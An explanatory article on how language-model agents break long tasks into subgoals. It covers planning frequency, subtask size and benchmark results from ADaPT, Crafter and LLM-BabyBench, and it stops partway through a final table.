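# How language-model agents split long tasks into subgoals, and where this fails

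## What subgoals are and why an agent uses them

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, calls a tool (a program that edits a file, runs code or opens a web page), reads the result and acts again, until it or the software around it ends the run. Long tasks may need hundreds of these steps, so agents commonly split them into subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate state that the agent aims to reach on the way to its main goal, and a subtask is the work that gets it there. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) measure a task's length by the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. They find that on long tasks, even models that solve hard problems in a single pass lose track of earlier decisions, drift from the goal or declare half-finished work done.

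### A web application, from request to report

An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows the parts of such an agent at work. An engineer there wrote a one-sentence request for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that make up the game), behaviours for the characters and objects, and a mode for playing the finished game. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best coding model when the work began.

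The run began with the planner, which writes the subtasks. It expanded the sentence into a specification of 16 features in ten stages of work, or "sprints", and added sound, animation and shareable links that nobody had requested. The engineer had told it to describe the product and leave the technical details open, fearing that a wrong detail in the plan would carry through into everything built on it.

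The executor carries out the subtasks, and the verifier decides whether a subgoal has been reached. In this example, the executor took one feature at a time and wrote the code through tool calls. Before each sprint, it agreed with the verifier on a written description of what "done" would mean. The description for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The verifier then opened the application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded the sprint. If the grade on any criterion was below the threshold, the verifier sent the work back with a list of faults. One model played all three roles under different instructions. In other systems, the verifier may be an ordinary test program or a person.

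The harness is the software that supplies the prompts, tools, task lists, checks and stopping rules. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from the model because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. The harness also manages the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. A run of several hours can overflow this window. The harness can then summarize the earlier part of the run, or restart the model with notes from the previous session. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted in InfoQ's (2026) report on the experiment, said that "every new context window is amnesia." A list of subtasks saved in a file remains available after the context window changes. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes an earlier design in which a first agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a stored list of features before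 any other work begins.

An agent normally ends a run by reporting that the work is complete, and the user has to decide how far to trust that report. The engineer also gave the game-maker request to a single agent without the harness. The application it built looked about right when opened, but the characters on the screen did not respond to the keyboard. The code that defined them had no working connection to the code that ran the game, and nothing visible pointed to the fault. The version from the full harness was playable, though its physics were rough and one wall was too high to jump. That version cost more than 20 times as much. This was one request, judged by the person who built the harness, so it illustrates the method but cannot measure its benefit.

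The benefit of subgoals also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and asked for a music production program, and the executor worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner because without it the executor started coding immediately and built an application with fewer features. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the general point that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

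### Why splitting saves computation

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, describe splitting as two operations. With E for the environment and g for the goal, the agent first computes

g₀, g₁, …, gₙ = decompose(E, g)

and then, for each subgoal gᵢ, a separate sequence of actions

pᵢ = sub-plan(E, gᵢ).

Subgoals help an agent by replacing one long search with several short ones. Suppose a task takes 12 steps, with 3 choices at every step. An agent that searches blindly for the right sequence has 3¹² = 531,441 candidates to consider. Now suppose it knows two correct subgoals, one state to reach after step 4 and another after step 8. It can then search three four-step stretches separately, each with 3⁴ = 81 candidates, for a total of 3 × 81 = 243. The subgoals reduce the search by a factor of 2,187.

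In general, b choices at each of d steps give bᵈ possible sequences. If waypoints divide the task into stretches of m steps and the agent searches each stretch separately, the total is (d/m) × bᵐ. For a fixed m, the first number grows exponentially with the length of the task and the second grows in proportion to it. With three choices per step, a 24-step task has about 282 billion candidate sequences without waypoints and 486 with a waypoint every four steps.

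Research on automated planning established this well before language models. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit work by Richard Korf in 1987 and Craig Knoblock in 1991 with reducing search from exponential to linear, and show that several agents working at the same time can reduce it further, to logarithmic complexity. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* derives the reduction to linear search only under a stated set of assumptions, then adds experiments in domains where those assumptions do not strictly hold.

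The split in the 12-step example works only if each waypoint is reachable from the one before and the goal is reachable from the last. If the state after step 4 is a dead end, the agent can search every later stretch in full and find nothing, and it then has to go back and choose another waypoint. Even correct waypoints can lead the agent to a worse route, because the best route to the goal may pass through neither of them.

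Reaching one subgoal can also undo another. Korf (1985) gave the 2×2×2 version of Rubik's Cube as an example. Its goal divides naturally into subgoals, but every algorithm then known had to undo some of the subgoals it had already reached before it could finish. An agent that refused to undo any subgoal it had reached would get stuck. Similarly, in software, the code for a new feature can break an old one.

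The agent also needs some way to recognize when it has reached a waypoint. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly must expect to test half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the expected number of trials falls to 10 × 50 = 500. The click lets the burglar verify each dial separately, and without it, working on one dial at a time would not shorten the search.

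A language model's training already steers it towards plausible next steps, so it does not list all possible sequences. Simon's human problem solvers similarly avoid most of the search by retrying what worked on similar problems. The factor of 2,187 therefore shows how fast blind search grows and is not an estimate of what a real agent saves. Splitting also has drawbacks. According to Huang and colleagues, the model must generate extra text, and when a plan has dozens of subtasks, the limited context window leads the model to forget earlier parts of the plan.

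### Watchmakers, rooms and doors

Herbert Simon was also interested in reducing the amount of work lost when something goes wrong. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts and must put down the piece in hand whenever the telephone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current group.

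If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus finishes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 44 times in a million. Hora finishes a group of ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten. Hora has to assemble 111 groups per watch, but he loses only about 5 parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Tempus loses about 100. From these figures, Simon estimated that Tempus needs some 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. He applied the parable to problem solving, where a partial result that recognizably brings the goal closer corresponds to a stable group. For an agent, that would be a feature that works, has passed its check and is saved. A group with a hidden fault would also be stable, so Hora would build it into the watch.

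Whether a task can be split this way depends on how its parts are connected. Simon calls a favourable structure a nearly decomposable system, one in which the links between the parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions inside each room. Heat evens out within a room in hours and across the whole building in days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period, while over a long one it depends only on the overall temperature of the other rooms, not on the temperature in every corner.

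The game maker fits this description fairly well. An agent can build most of the sprite editor without thinking about the sound. But the editors and the game must use the same definition of a character, and the single agent's version failed at this link. Checking each editor separately could have missed the failure.

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, supplied a formal account of the subtask itself. The usual model there is the Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses one action per time step and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended it with what they called options. An option has three components:

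- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy π, which selects actions while it runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is opening a door. The agent may begin wherever there is a door, the policy has it reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. After each action, the option either ends, with the probability β assigns to the new state, or continues. When it ends, the agent selects another option. A single action is an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between "open the door" and "move one finger" by the same method, and can plan with long behaviours as if each were one move.

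A subtask in a language-model agent has much the same parts, usually described in English instead of mathematics. In the game maker, the agreed description of "done" served as the termination condition. The mathematical version helps distinguish ending from succeeding, which are easily confused in ordinary speech. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot with an option for docking with its battery charger, which ends when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight. They also allow options to time out. A subtask that has stopped may therefore not have reached its subgoal, and the agent needs a further observation to find out whether it did.

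### Optimizers and satisficers

An optimizer, or maximizer, keeps looking for the best result it can find by its measure of success, while a satisficer accepts the first result that meets a set threshold. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Simon formalized it in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. That paper does not use the word "satisfice", but Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) list satisficing among the themes of their note on it, *Simon's bounded rationality*.

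Simon illustrates satisficing with the sale of a house. A satisficer decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. An optimizer wants the highest price obtainable, and so has to consider what later buyers might pay. The satisficer's threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, tends to rise when good offers come easily and fall when they don't.

Simon argued that people choose this way because they lack the information and computing capacity to do otherwise, and he used chess to show how much computation this saves. A player at move 20 can look for a clearly winning position to reach by move 30, and then for a move that leads there whatever the opponent does. That position serves as a subgoal. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In two positions that Simon tried, searching for a "good"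 move instead of the "best" one left fewer than 100 continuations to examine.

Someone who stops at a threshold may be a maximizer rather than a satisficer. In an appendix, Simon works out the acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers. On any given day, it equals the price the seller can expect on average by refusing today's offer and choosing well from then on. This seller also takes the first offer above a threshold, but sets it to maximize the expected sale price. To tell this seller from a satisficer, one would have to know how each set their threshold.

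An agent can fail in several ways when it splits a long task into subtasks. The planner may make subtasks too large for the executor to complete, or so small that most of the run is spent handing work from one to the next. A small error in an early subtask may carry into the later ones that build on it and compound. The agent may also mark a subtask as done without checking the result, for example when the characters on the screen still do not move.

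## When to plan: before acting, at every step or after a failure

An agent's designer has to decide whether the agent will write a complete plan before it acts, choose one action at a time, or attempt the task first and split it only if the attempt fails. Each approach makes different assumptions about the environment and goes wrong when those assumptions are false.

### Three procedures for one task

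Suppose a user asks an agent to put a clean mug on the desk in a house the agent has never seen. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent types commands to move around a simulated household and reads what happens.

An agent that writes the full plan first proceeds like this:

1. The planner lists every subtask: look for a mug on the countertop, then in the cabinet, then in the drawer; clean it in the sink; put it on the desk.
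2. The executor carries out the subtasks in that order.
3. The run ends after the last subtask, or earlier if the agent cannot complete one that it needs.

The planner has to guess what the house looks like. If the only mug is in the microwave, the search fails and the agent can't revise its plan. A more detailed plan contains more guesses, and Prasad and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions in a ten-step plan can cause cascading errors.

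ReAct, a method from 2022 whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting", alternates between the two:

1. The model writes a short thought about what to do next, for example that the countertop is a likely place for a mug.
2. It takes one action.
3. It reads the result, which the harness adds to the history of the run.
4. It goes back to the first step, until it judges the task complete or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

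A ReAct agent can start without knowing the house, because every action reveals a little more of it. This approach relies on the model being able to pick a sensible next action from what it has seen so far, and on a wrong action doing little harm. The overall plan exists only in the accumulated text, and the model has to keep track of it while choosing each action. In one run that Prasad and colleagues present, after the history had grown long, the agent strayed from its own milestones and acted on the wrong object.

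ADaPT, short for "as-needed decomposition and planning", postpones the plan until the agent needs one:

1. The executor, which is itself a ReAct agent, attempts the whole task.
2. If it reports "task completed", the procedure ends.
3. If it reports "task failed" or runs out of actions, the planner splits the task into a few subtasks, typically three to five. The planner also states whether all of them have to succeed (AND) or one is enough (OR).
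4. The procedure starts again at step 1 for each subtask, down to a maximum depth.

For the mug, the planner first splits the task into "find and take a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk". If the executor then fails to find a mug, the planner splits only that subtask, into searching the countertop OR the cabinet OR the drawer. The agent does extra planning only for the subtask that failed, so nobody has to predict which one that will be.

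ADaPT assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. If an agent has already ordered the wrong sofa, a better plan helps little. ADaPT also relies on the executor to recognize its own failures, because it stops splitting a task when the executor reports success, even if the report is false.

### ADaPT's results in 2023

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, and on TextCraft, a crafting game in which many ingredients have recipes of their own. With a maximum depth of 1, ADaPT has only its executor, so it amounts to plain ReAct. A maximum depth of 2 allows one split, and a maximum depth of 3 allows the planner to split a subtask again.

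On the development tasks of all three environments, ADaPT's success rate rose with each increase in maximum depth from 1 to 3. It went from 38.4% to 58.3% on ALFWorld and from 27.5% to 47.5% on WebShop. On TextCraft's test tasks, ReAct succeeded on 26.9% of recipes two levels deep, while ADaPT, with a maximum depth of 4, succeeded on 78.2%. On recipes three levels deep, the rates were 1.8% for ReAct and 38.7% for ADaPT. ADaPT split the harder tasks further, reaching an average depth of 1.9 in its successful runs on two-level recipes and 2.8 on three-level ones.

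The test results also allow a comparison with full plans (success rates in per cent):

| Procedure, with GPT-3.5 | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan first | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

Full plans did better than ReAct on TextCraft and much worse on WebShop. This could be because TextCraft shows the agent the relevant recipes at the start, so a planner can work out the ingredients before acting, while a planner in WebShop cannot predict what a search will return. However, the figures come from single runs on 100 to 200 tasks, and the eight-point gap on TextCraft is not large for a sample of that size.

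ADaPT also relies on the model to judge whether it has succeeded. On WebShop, the model overestimated its success rate by more than 30 percentage points, so ADaPT often stopped when splitting the task again might have helped. The model overestimated its success only slightly on ALFWorld and TextCraft, where success depends on whether the agent has the required object.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models complete many of these tasks without separate planning. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 scored 83.6 on ALFWorld households outside the training set without writing a plan in advance. They then trained a separate planner to write a plan before the run. The executor still acted step by step, but could refer to the plan as it did so.

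Averaged over WebShop, ALFWorld and a set of simulated science experiments, a good plan written in advance raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) from 39.5 to 59.4, GPT-4.1 (2025) from 75.5 to 82.2, and GPT-5 (2025) from 84.5 to 88.1. The stronger models gained far fewer points, partly because they had less room to improve. As a share of the points each model was missing, the gain fell more slowly, from about 33% for the Llama model to 27% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for GPT-5.

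To train the planner, Si and colleagues ran executors with and without each plan. The planner received a reward when the plan improved the result, and a larger one when the executor also needed fewer actions. This measures how much a plan helps at the start of a run, but an agent already following a plan has to decide whether a new one would help more.

### What a new plan is worth

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat every step as a choice between keeping the current plan and writing another. Let cₜ be the agent's context at step t, pₜ₋₁ the plan it already has and pₜ a new one. V(c, p) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it continues from context c under plan p. The planning advantage is the expected gain from switching:

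A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]

The expectation E averages over the new plans that the model might write. Against this gain stands a cost with three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The agent should write a new plan only when A_plan is greater than C_plan. The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. Latency is the cost of the time spent planning, which matters for a robot but is zero in a game that waits for the player's move. The last part is the cost of instability, which Paglieri and colleagues model as

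C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. An agent that often writes mediocre plans keeps changing direction. If its plans were perfect (Q = 1), this cost would vanish however often it planned. The researchers never calculate the instability cost directly. They treat it as an explanation for reward that the agent loses.

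Replanning is most worthwhile after a surprise. Suppose the mug agent is partway through a plan with a 60% chance of success, a new plan would raise that to 65% on average, and success is worth 1. The planning advantage is 0.05, so replanning is worthwhile only if the combined penalty for its tokens, delay and instability is less than 0.05. If the agent then opens the last drawer on its list and finds no mug, the old plan's chance of success drops to almost nothing, and the advantage of a new plan rises to more than 0.6.

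Paglieri and colleagues measured the effect of planning frequency by prompting Llama-3.3-70B (2024) either never to plan or to plan every k steps, with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They ran each version from 100 random seeds in two environments. The first was Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights off creatures and earns reward for 22 achievements. The second was a graph search in which the agent had to reach a target in a network but could see only the nearby part.

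In both environments, agents performed best when they planned at intermediate frequencies. In Crafter, agents that planned every four steps earned a reward of 0.379, compared with 0.343 for those that never planned and 0.349 for those that planned at every step. The agent that always planned wrote 69 times as many tokens as the one that never planned, but its reward was only 0.006 higher.

The graph search gives some evidence about the cause. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often an agent returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier, and the agent that planned at every step did this most often. This would be expected if each new plan overturned the last, since the harness removes the old plan from the context when the model writes a new one. But the agent that never planned also backtracked a great deal, so having no plan can cause backtracking too. Constant planning also produces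 longer contexts, which Paglieri and colleagues suggest may dilute the model's attention to what matters, and the backtracking count does not rule out this explanation.

The best planning frequency also differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) did best in the graph search when it planned once at the start or not at all, perhaps because the task was too easy to need a plan. It did worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the tag for a plan with the tags it uses for its own reasoning. Planning at every step was a poor choice in most of these tests, but the four-step interval is a result from one model in one game.

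### Why "plan only when necessary" failed

When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models did not interpret the instruction consistently. They often either planned at every step or never planned.

The instruction is hard to follow because, according to the formula for the planning advantage, the model has to compare its prospects under the current plan with its prospects under a plan it has not yet written. The word "necessary" gives it no way to estimate either.

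Rewarding good results was not enough to teach a model when to plan. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained in Crafter by reinforcement learning and could choose when to plan, it earned a lower reward than the same model trained without planning, and it wrote more than 20 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, and this model did not yet alternate usefully between planning and acting.

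Training the 8B model to imitate a larger model before reinforcement learning made the difference. The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at an interval that the researchers drew at random for each game, between 2 and 12 steps. These games demonstrated how to write a plan and keep to it for several steps. Because the timing of the plans was random, the 8B model had to learn from the rewards when a plan was needed.

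| Model | Training in Crafter | When it plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards only | Its own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation, then rewards | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
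| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation, then rewards | Its own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The trained 8B model slightly outscored the best version of the 70B model, 0.387 to 0.379, with 85% fewer tokens. But only the 8B model had been trained on Crafter, so this result doesn't show that good timing makes up for a smaller model. The last two rows are a fairer comparison. Both models learned to imitate the same actions and then trained on rewards, but only one learned with plans. It scored 0.387, compared with 0.298 for the other.

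Even the trained agent's plans were often poor. According to GPT-5 mini, which acted as a judge, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. It neither finished the other 39% in time nor had a clear reason to drop them. When a person wrote the plans, the same agent reached the diamonds that complete the game, which it never did alone, although this took about 20 attempts. Better timing could not have made up for the agent's worse plans.

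### Greedy steps and full plans

Planning too often is one weakness of step-by-step agents. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that they have a deeper one. In their account, an agent that reasons one step at a time follows a greedy policy. In each state s, it takes the action a with the highest immediate score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ u(s, a)

The score u measures how good an action looks now, which may not reflect where it leads. Suppose an agent can follow two links. The first scores 0.6 and leads to a dead end, while the second scores 0.5 and leads to the answer. A greedy agent takes the first link every time. Its loss grows with the value of the answer, so there is no limit to how badly a greedy policy can do in the worst case. Beam search, which keeps the few best-scoring paths open instead of one, has the same problem. If enough dead ends score higher than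 the right path, the search drops that path at the first step.

Wang and colleagues tested this on questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and things. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, the agent goes from the film to the director, then to a town. Every question came with a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B (2024).

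Accuracy fell quickly as questions required more steps. The researchers also built in traps, which were actions that scored well immediately but led to a worse part of the graph. The greedy agent chose a trap as its first move 55.6% of the time, and after its first error of any kind it recovered in only 5.4% of cases. Beam search fell into traps more often, 71.9% of the time, but recovered somewhat better. The differences between the strategies disappeared when the researchers forced every agent to begin with the correct action, and every agent failed when forced into a trap.

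An alternative, FLARE, simulates several sequences of actions, three steps deep by default. A language model compares and scores the simulated outcomes, and FLARE uses the scores to rate the first action of each sequence. The agent takes the highest-rated first action, then repeats the process. FLARE cut the trap rate to 17.8% and raised recovery to 29.7%. It also raised accuracy on one set of questions from 59.8% to 71.8%, averaged over four models from 2024 and two agent frameworks.

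FLARE plans before every action, although doing so hurt the agents in Crafter. The instability formula could reconcile the two results, because the harm from frequent planning depends on the quality of the plans. FLARE tests its options before choosing one, and in a knowledge graph it can look up exactly where each action leads. An agent in an online shop has to guess what the next page will contain, so its simulations would be less reliable.

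Wang and colleagues give stronger evidence that the models they tested were greedy than that step-by-step agents have a fundamental limit. Their proof covers agents that rank actions by a local score, and only experiments can show whether a given model behaves this way. On ALFWorld, ReAct completed 61.3% of tasks and ReAct with FLARE completed 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts completed 77.4% without FLARE's search. Training can evidently supply much of the foresight that FLARE gets from simulation, and recent models receive far more of this training than the 2024 models in the main experiments.

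*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step agents with agents that wrote a complete plan of tool calls and replanned only when needed. The tasks were questions over knowledge bases and questions that combine several facts. The experiments varied the number of steps and branches in a question and the reliability of the tools. The agents with complete plans matched the accuracy of the step-by-step agents in all these conditions and used a third to half as many tokens.

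Both studies deal with looking up linked facts, and their findings can both be true even though they seem to disagree about how good step-by-step agents are. Full plans could match step-by-step reasoning in accuracy because both get the same long questions wrong, while a search that simulates outcomes could still beat both. A plan written before the first tool call can lead to the same dead end that a greedy agent reaches, because the agent has not yet tested where the plan's steps lead.

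Otani and colleagues' result, which applies to well-defined questions over data, counts against a common reason for working step by step, the belief that an agent must reconsider after every action to adapt. Chen and colleagues cite the result in their survey and argue that the best time to plan depends on how uncertain the environment is. They add that the study challenges step-by-step planning as a default but does not directly test their claim. A direct test would run the same agents in environments that differ only in predictability, and as of July 2026 Chen and colleagues considered that test still to be done.

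### What should decide the choice

Replanning only after a surprise should save more work when the task is predictable. For a rough estimate, suppose a task takes n steps and each step has a probability q of a surprise that makes the current plan useless. An agent that plans at every step writes n plans. An agent that writes a full plan at the start and replans only after a surprise writes about 1 + qn. For 40 steps and a 5% chance of surprise, that is 3 plans instead of 40. At a 50% chance it is 21, and the saving may disappear because a full plan is longer than a thought about the next action. Plans that state only the main stages stay usable after more surprises than detailed ones, but give the executor less guidance.

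Replanning only after a failure depends on the agent noticing the failure. It suits tasks where failures are obvious, such as a program crashing. In WebShop, GPT-3.5 often mistook a poor product match for a good one, so an agent that replanned only after a failure would have continued with its original plan. Where failures are hard to see, reviewing the plan every few steps is safer, even though some reviews will be unnecessary.

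The choice also depends on whether the agent can undo its actions. ADaPT's method of trying first works well in a text game, where a failed search wastes only a few moves, but it is poorly suited to deleting files or sending payments. Before an irreversible action, the agent has good reason to compare several possible outcomes, as FLARE does, even if this uses many tokens. For reversible actions, the comparison may take more work than fixing the mistakes it prevents.

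Stronger models seem to need fewer plans, but GPT-5 still gained from a plan written in advance, as did Claude Opus 4.6 in the Anthropic experiment. For software, where tests reveal many failures and version control can undo most changes, this favours a short plan at the start and a new one when a test fails. The experiments in Crafter suggest that a designer can easily check this choice for a particular agent by running the same tasks with no plan, one plan, a plan every few steps and a plan at every step, then comparing the results and token use. The designer should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, since the best planning interval differed between Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

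## How large each subtask should be

An agent that writes a plan also has to choose its grain, the size of the subtasks. For the game maker, "build the editors" is a coarse subtask and "add an undo button to the sprite editor" is a fine one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) defines grain as the number of steps in each subtask. It uses the finest grain, one step per subtask, and corrects errors by voting. Most agents use much larger subtasks. The right size depends on how far the executor can get without a mistake and how much overhead there is in passing work from one subtask to the next.

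### Signs that subtasks are too large or too small

While an executor works on a coarse subtask, its context window fills with search results, file contents and abandoned attempts. According to Anthropic, models tend to lose coherence as the window fills, and some start wrapping up early when they seem to be near the limit. They may also drop instructions. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has lost a formatting requirement from the original request by the time it finishes researching a topic on the web and edits a document.

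A coarse subtask also leaves steps for the executor to work out, and the executor may skip some of them. If the result fails its check, the agent may have to redo a lot of work to fix a small error. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) calls this problem "coarse repair".

When subtasks are too small, the agent makes many short calls, and much of the text summarizes the state of the work for the next call. Several executors may run the same search because none has seen the others' results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) warns that frequent summaries and resets may also disrupt reasoning that needs to continue across them. A very detailed plan also settles details before the agent knows enough to choose them. If the plan names every function in the sprite editor, it may stop making sense once the executor has decided how to store a sprite.

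A requirement can get lost because a subtask was too long or because a handoff left it out. A developer can check which happened by looking at the instructions the executor received. If the requirement was there and the executor ignored it, the subtask was probably too long. If it was missing, the handoff lost it, and smaller subtasks would add more handoffs where this could happen again.

### A cost model

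Suppose a task takes N steps and the planner divides it into subtasks of m steps. The executor carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy, so it completes a subtask without error with probability pᵐ, which falls as the subtask gets longer. A check at the end of the subtask catches any error, and the executor then repeats the whole subtask, so it needs 1/pᵐ attempts on average.

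Each attempt also costs the equivalent of h extra steps, for reading the instructions, finding out what state the work is in and running the check. In addition, every handoff has a probability r of losing something that no check covers, such as the user's preference for metric units. The user notices this only in the finished result, and the agent has to do the whole task again. The expected cost of a correct result, measured in steps, is

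C(m) = (N/m) × (m + h)/pᵐ × 1/(1 − r)^(N/m)

The three factors are the number of subtasks, the expected cost of completing each one and the expected number of complete runs. For a task of 120 steps, with h = 5 and r = 1%, the costs for a weaker and a stronger model are:

| Steps per subtask | Number of subtasks | Cost at 95% step accuracy | Cost at 99% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 851 | 783 |
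| 5 | 24 | 395 | 321 |
| 10 | 12 | **339** | 225 |
| 24 | 5 | 522 | **194** |
| 40 | 3 | 1,083 | 208 |
| 120 | 1 | about 59,500 | 422 |

Among subtask sizes that divide 120 evenly, 10 steps is the most efficient for the weaker model and 24 for the stronger one. The stronger model makes a fifth as many errors per step, but its best subtask is only 2.4 times as long, because the best size grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of handoff overhead to error rate.

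Making subtasks too long wastes more work than making them too short. The stronger model does 16% more work than necessary if it uses the weaker model's 10-step subtasks. The weaker model does 54% more if it uses the stronger model's 24-step subtasks, and it would almost never finish without any splitting. A harness designed for an older model will therefore tend to waste some effort with a newer one, while a harness designed for a strong model may be unusable with a weak one.

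Better handoffs favour smaller subtasks. If h falls from 5 steps to 1 and r from 1% to 0.2%, the stronger model's best subtask size drops from 24 steps back to 10. A new model that makes fewer mistakes and writes better handoff notes might therefore need subtasks of about the same size as the old one did.

The numbers are invented, and the model optimistically assumes that the check catches every error within a subtask and that a late step is no riskier than an early one. In practice, some boundaries take more work than others. The handoff between the sprite editor and the sound system needs few notes, whereas one halfway through defining a character would need many. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, which varies subtask size for questions about value-added tax, likewise predicts that medium-sized subtasks will work best when the benefits of narrower work and easier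 repair outweigh the work of coordination.

### How far models get in a grid world

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani et al., 2025) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The test uses a grid of up to nine rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The prompt states the rules and lists the position of every object, so the model has nothing to discover. The current version covers seven models: Qwen2.5-72B from 2024; Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick from 2025; and Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2026.

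In one part of the test, Opus 4.6 had to write out every move to a red ball in a single room full of obstacles. It succeeded 99.7% of the time when the route needed 10 moves or fewer, 48.1% at 21 to 30 moves, and only 22.2% beyond 30. If the error rate per move were constant, the results on short routes would predict about 98% success on the longest ones. The cost model above therefore probably underestimates the risk of long subtasks, at least when the executor gets no feedback along the way.

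The route length at which success fell to 50% was about 30 moves for Kimi K2.5. It was between 23 and 25 moves for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, only 9 for GPT-5.4, and less than 7 for the three older models. This length is a version of the horizon length. A subtask of 18 moves would therefore have been reasonable for Kimi K2.5 but far too long for GPT-5.4. These figures are not a general ranking, because Malek and colleagues left each model's reasoning at its default setting, and Kimi K2.5 appeared to spend several minutes on each answer.

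The written reasoning of the Claude models suggests that the failures came from how they searched for a route. They proposed a route with one turn, checked it for obstacles, shifted it if something was in the way and tried again, without recording the routes they had ruled out. This worked well when a nearly direct route existed and poorly when the agent needed a long detour. The failures do not seem to come from misunderstanding the rules. When Malek and colleagues gave the models a sequence of 26 or more actions and asked where it would lead, Kimi K2.5 was right 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 77% of the time.

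### Plans that leave out the doors

Another part of LLM-BabyBench tested the plans themselves. The model had to split each mission into a list of subgoals of five kinds: go next to a position, open, close, pick up and drop. A hand-written program called OmniBot then turned the subgoals into moves. Each model attempted each of the 320 missions three times.

Malek and colleagues scored every list in two ways. The comprehension rate is the share of lists with which OmniBot succeeded when it could add subgoals whenever it got stuck. OmniBot did not know the mission, so it could open a door that blocked its way but could not supply a goal missing from the list. The precision rate is the share of lists with which OmniBot succeeded by following the list exactly as written. The models' comprehension rates were between 76% and 89%, and their precision rates were between 36% and 72%.

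These standards can differ widely. In one mission, the agent had to open a green door, then put a yellow ball next to a red box. It needed a list of 6 subgoals with OmniBot's help but 22 without it, because the longer list had to include the other doors on the route and the steps for putting the ball down, fetching a key for a blue door and picking the ball up again.

Precision fell steeply as missions required more subgoals (precision rate in per cent):

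| Model | 1–2 subgoals | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.9 | 70.9 | 58.9 | 36.6 | 0 |
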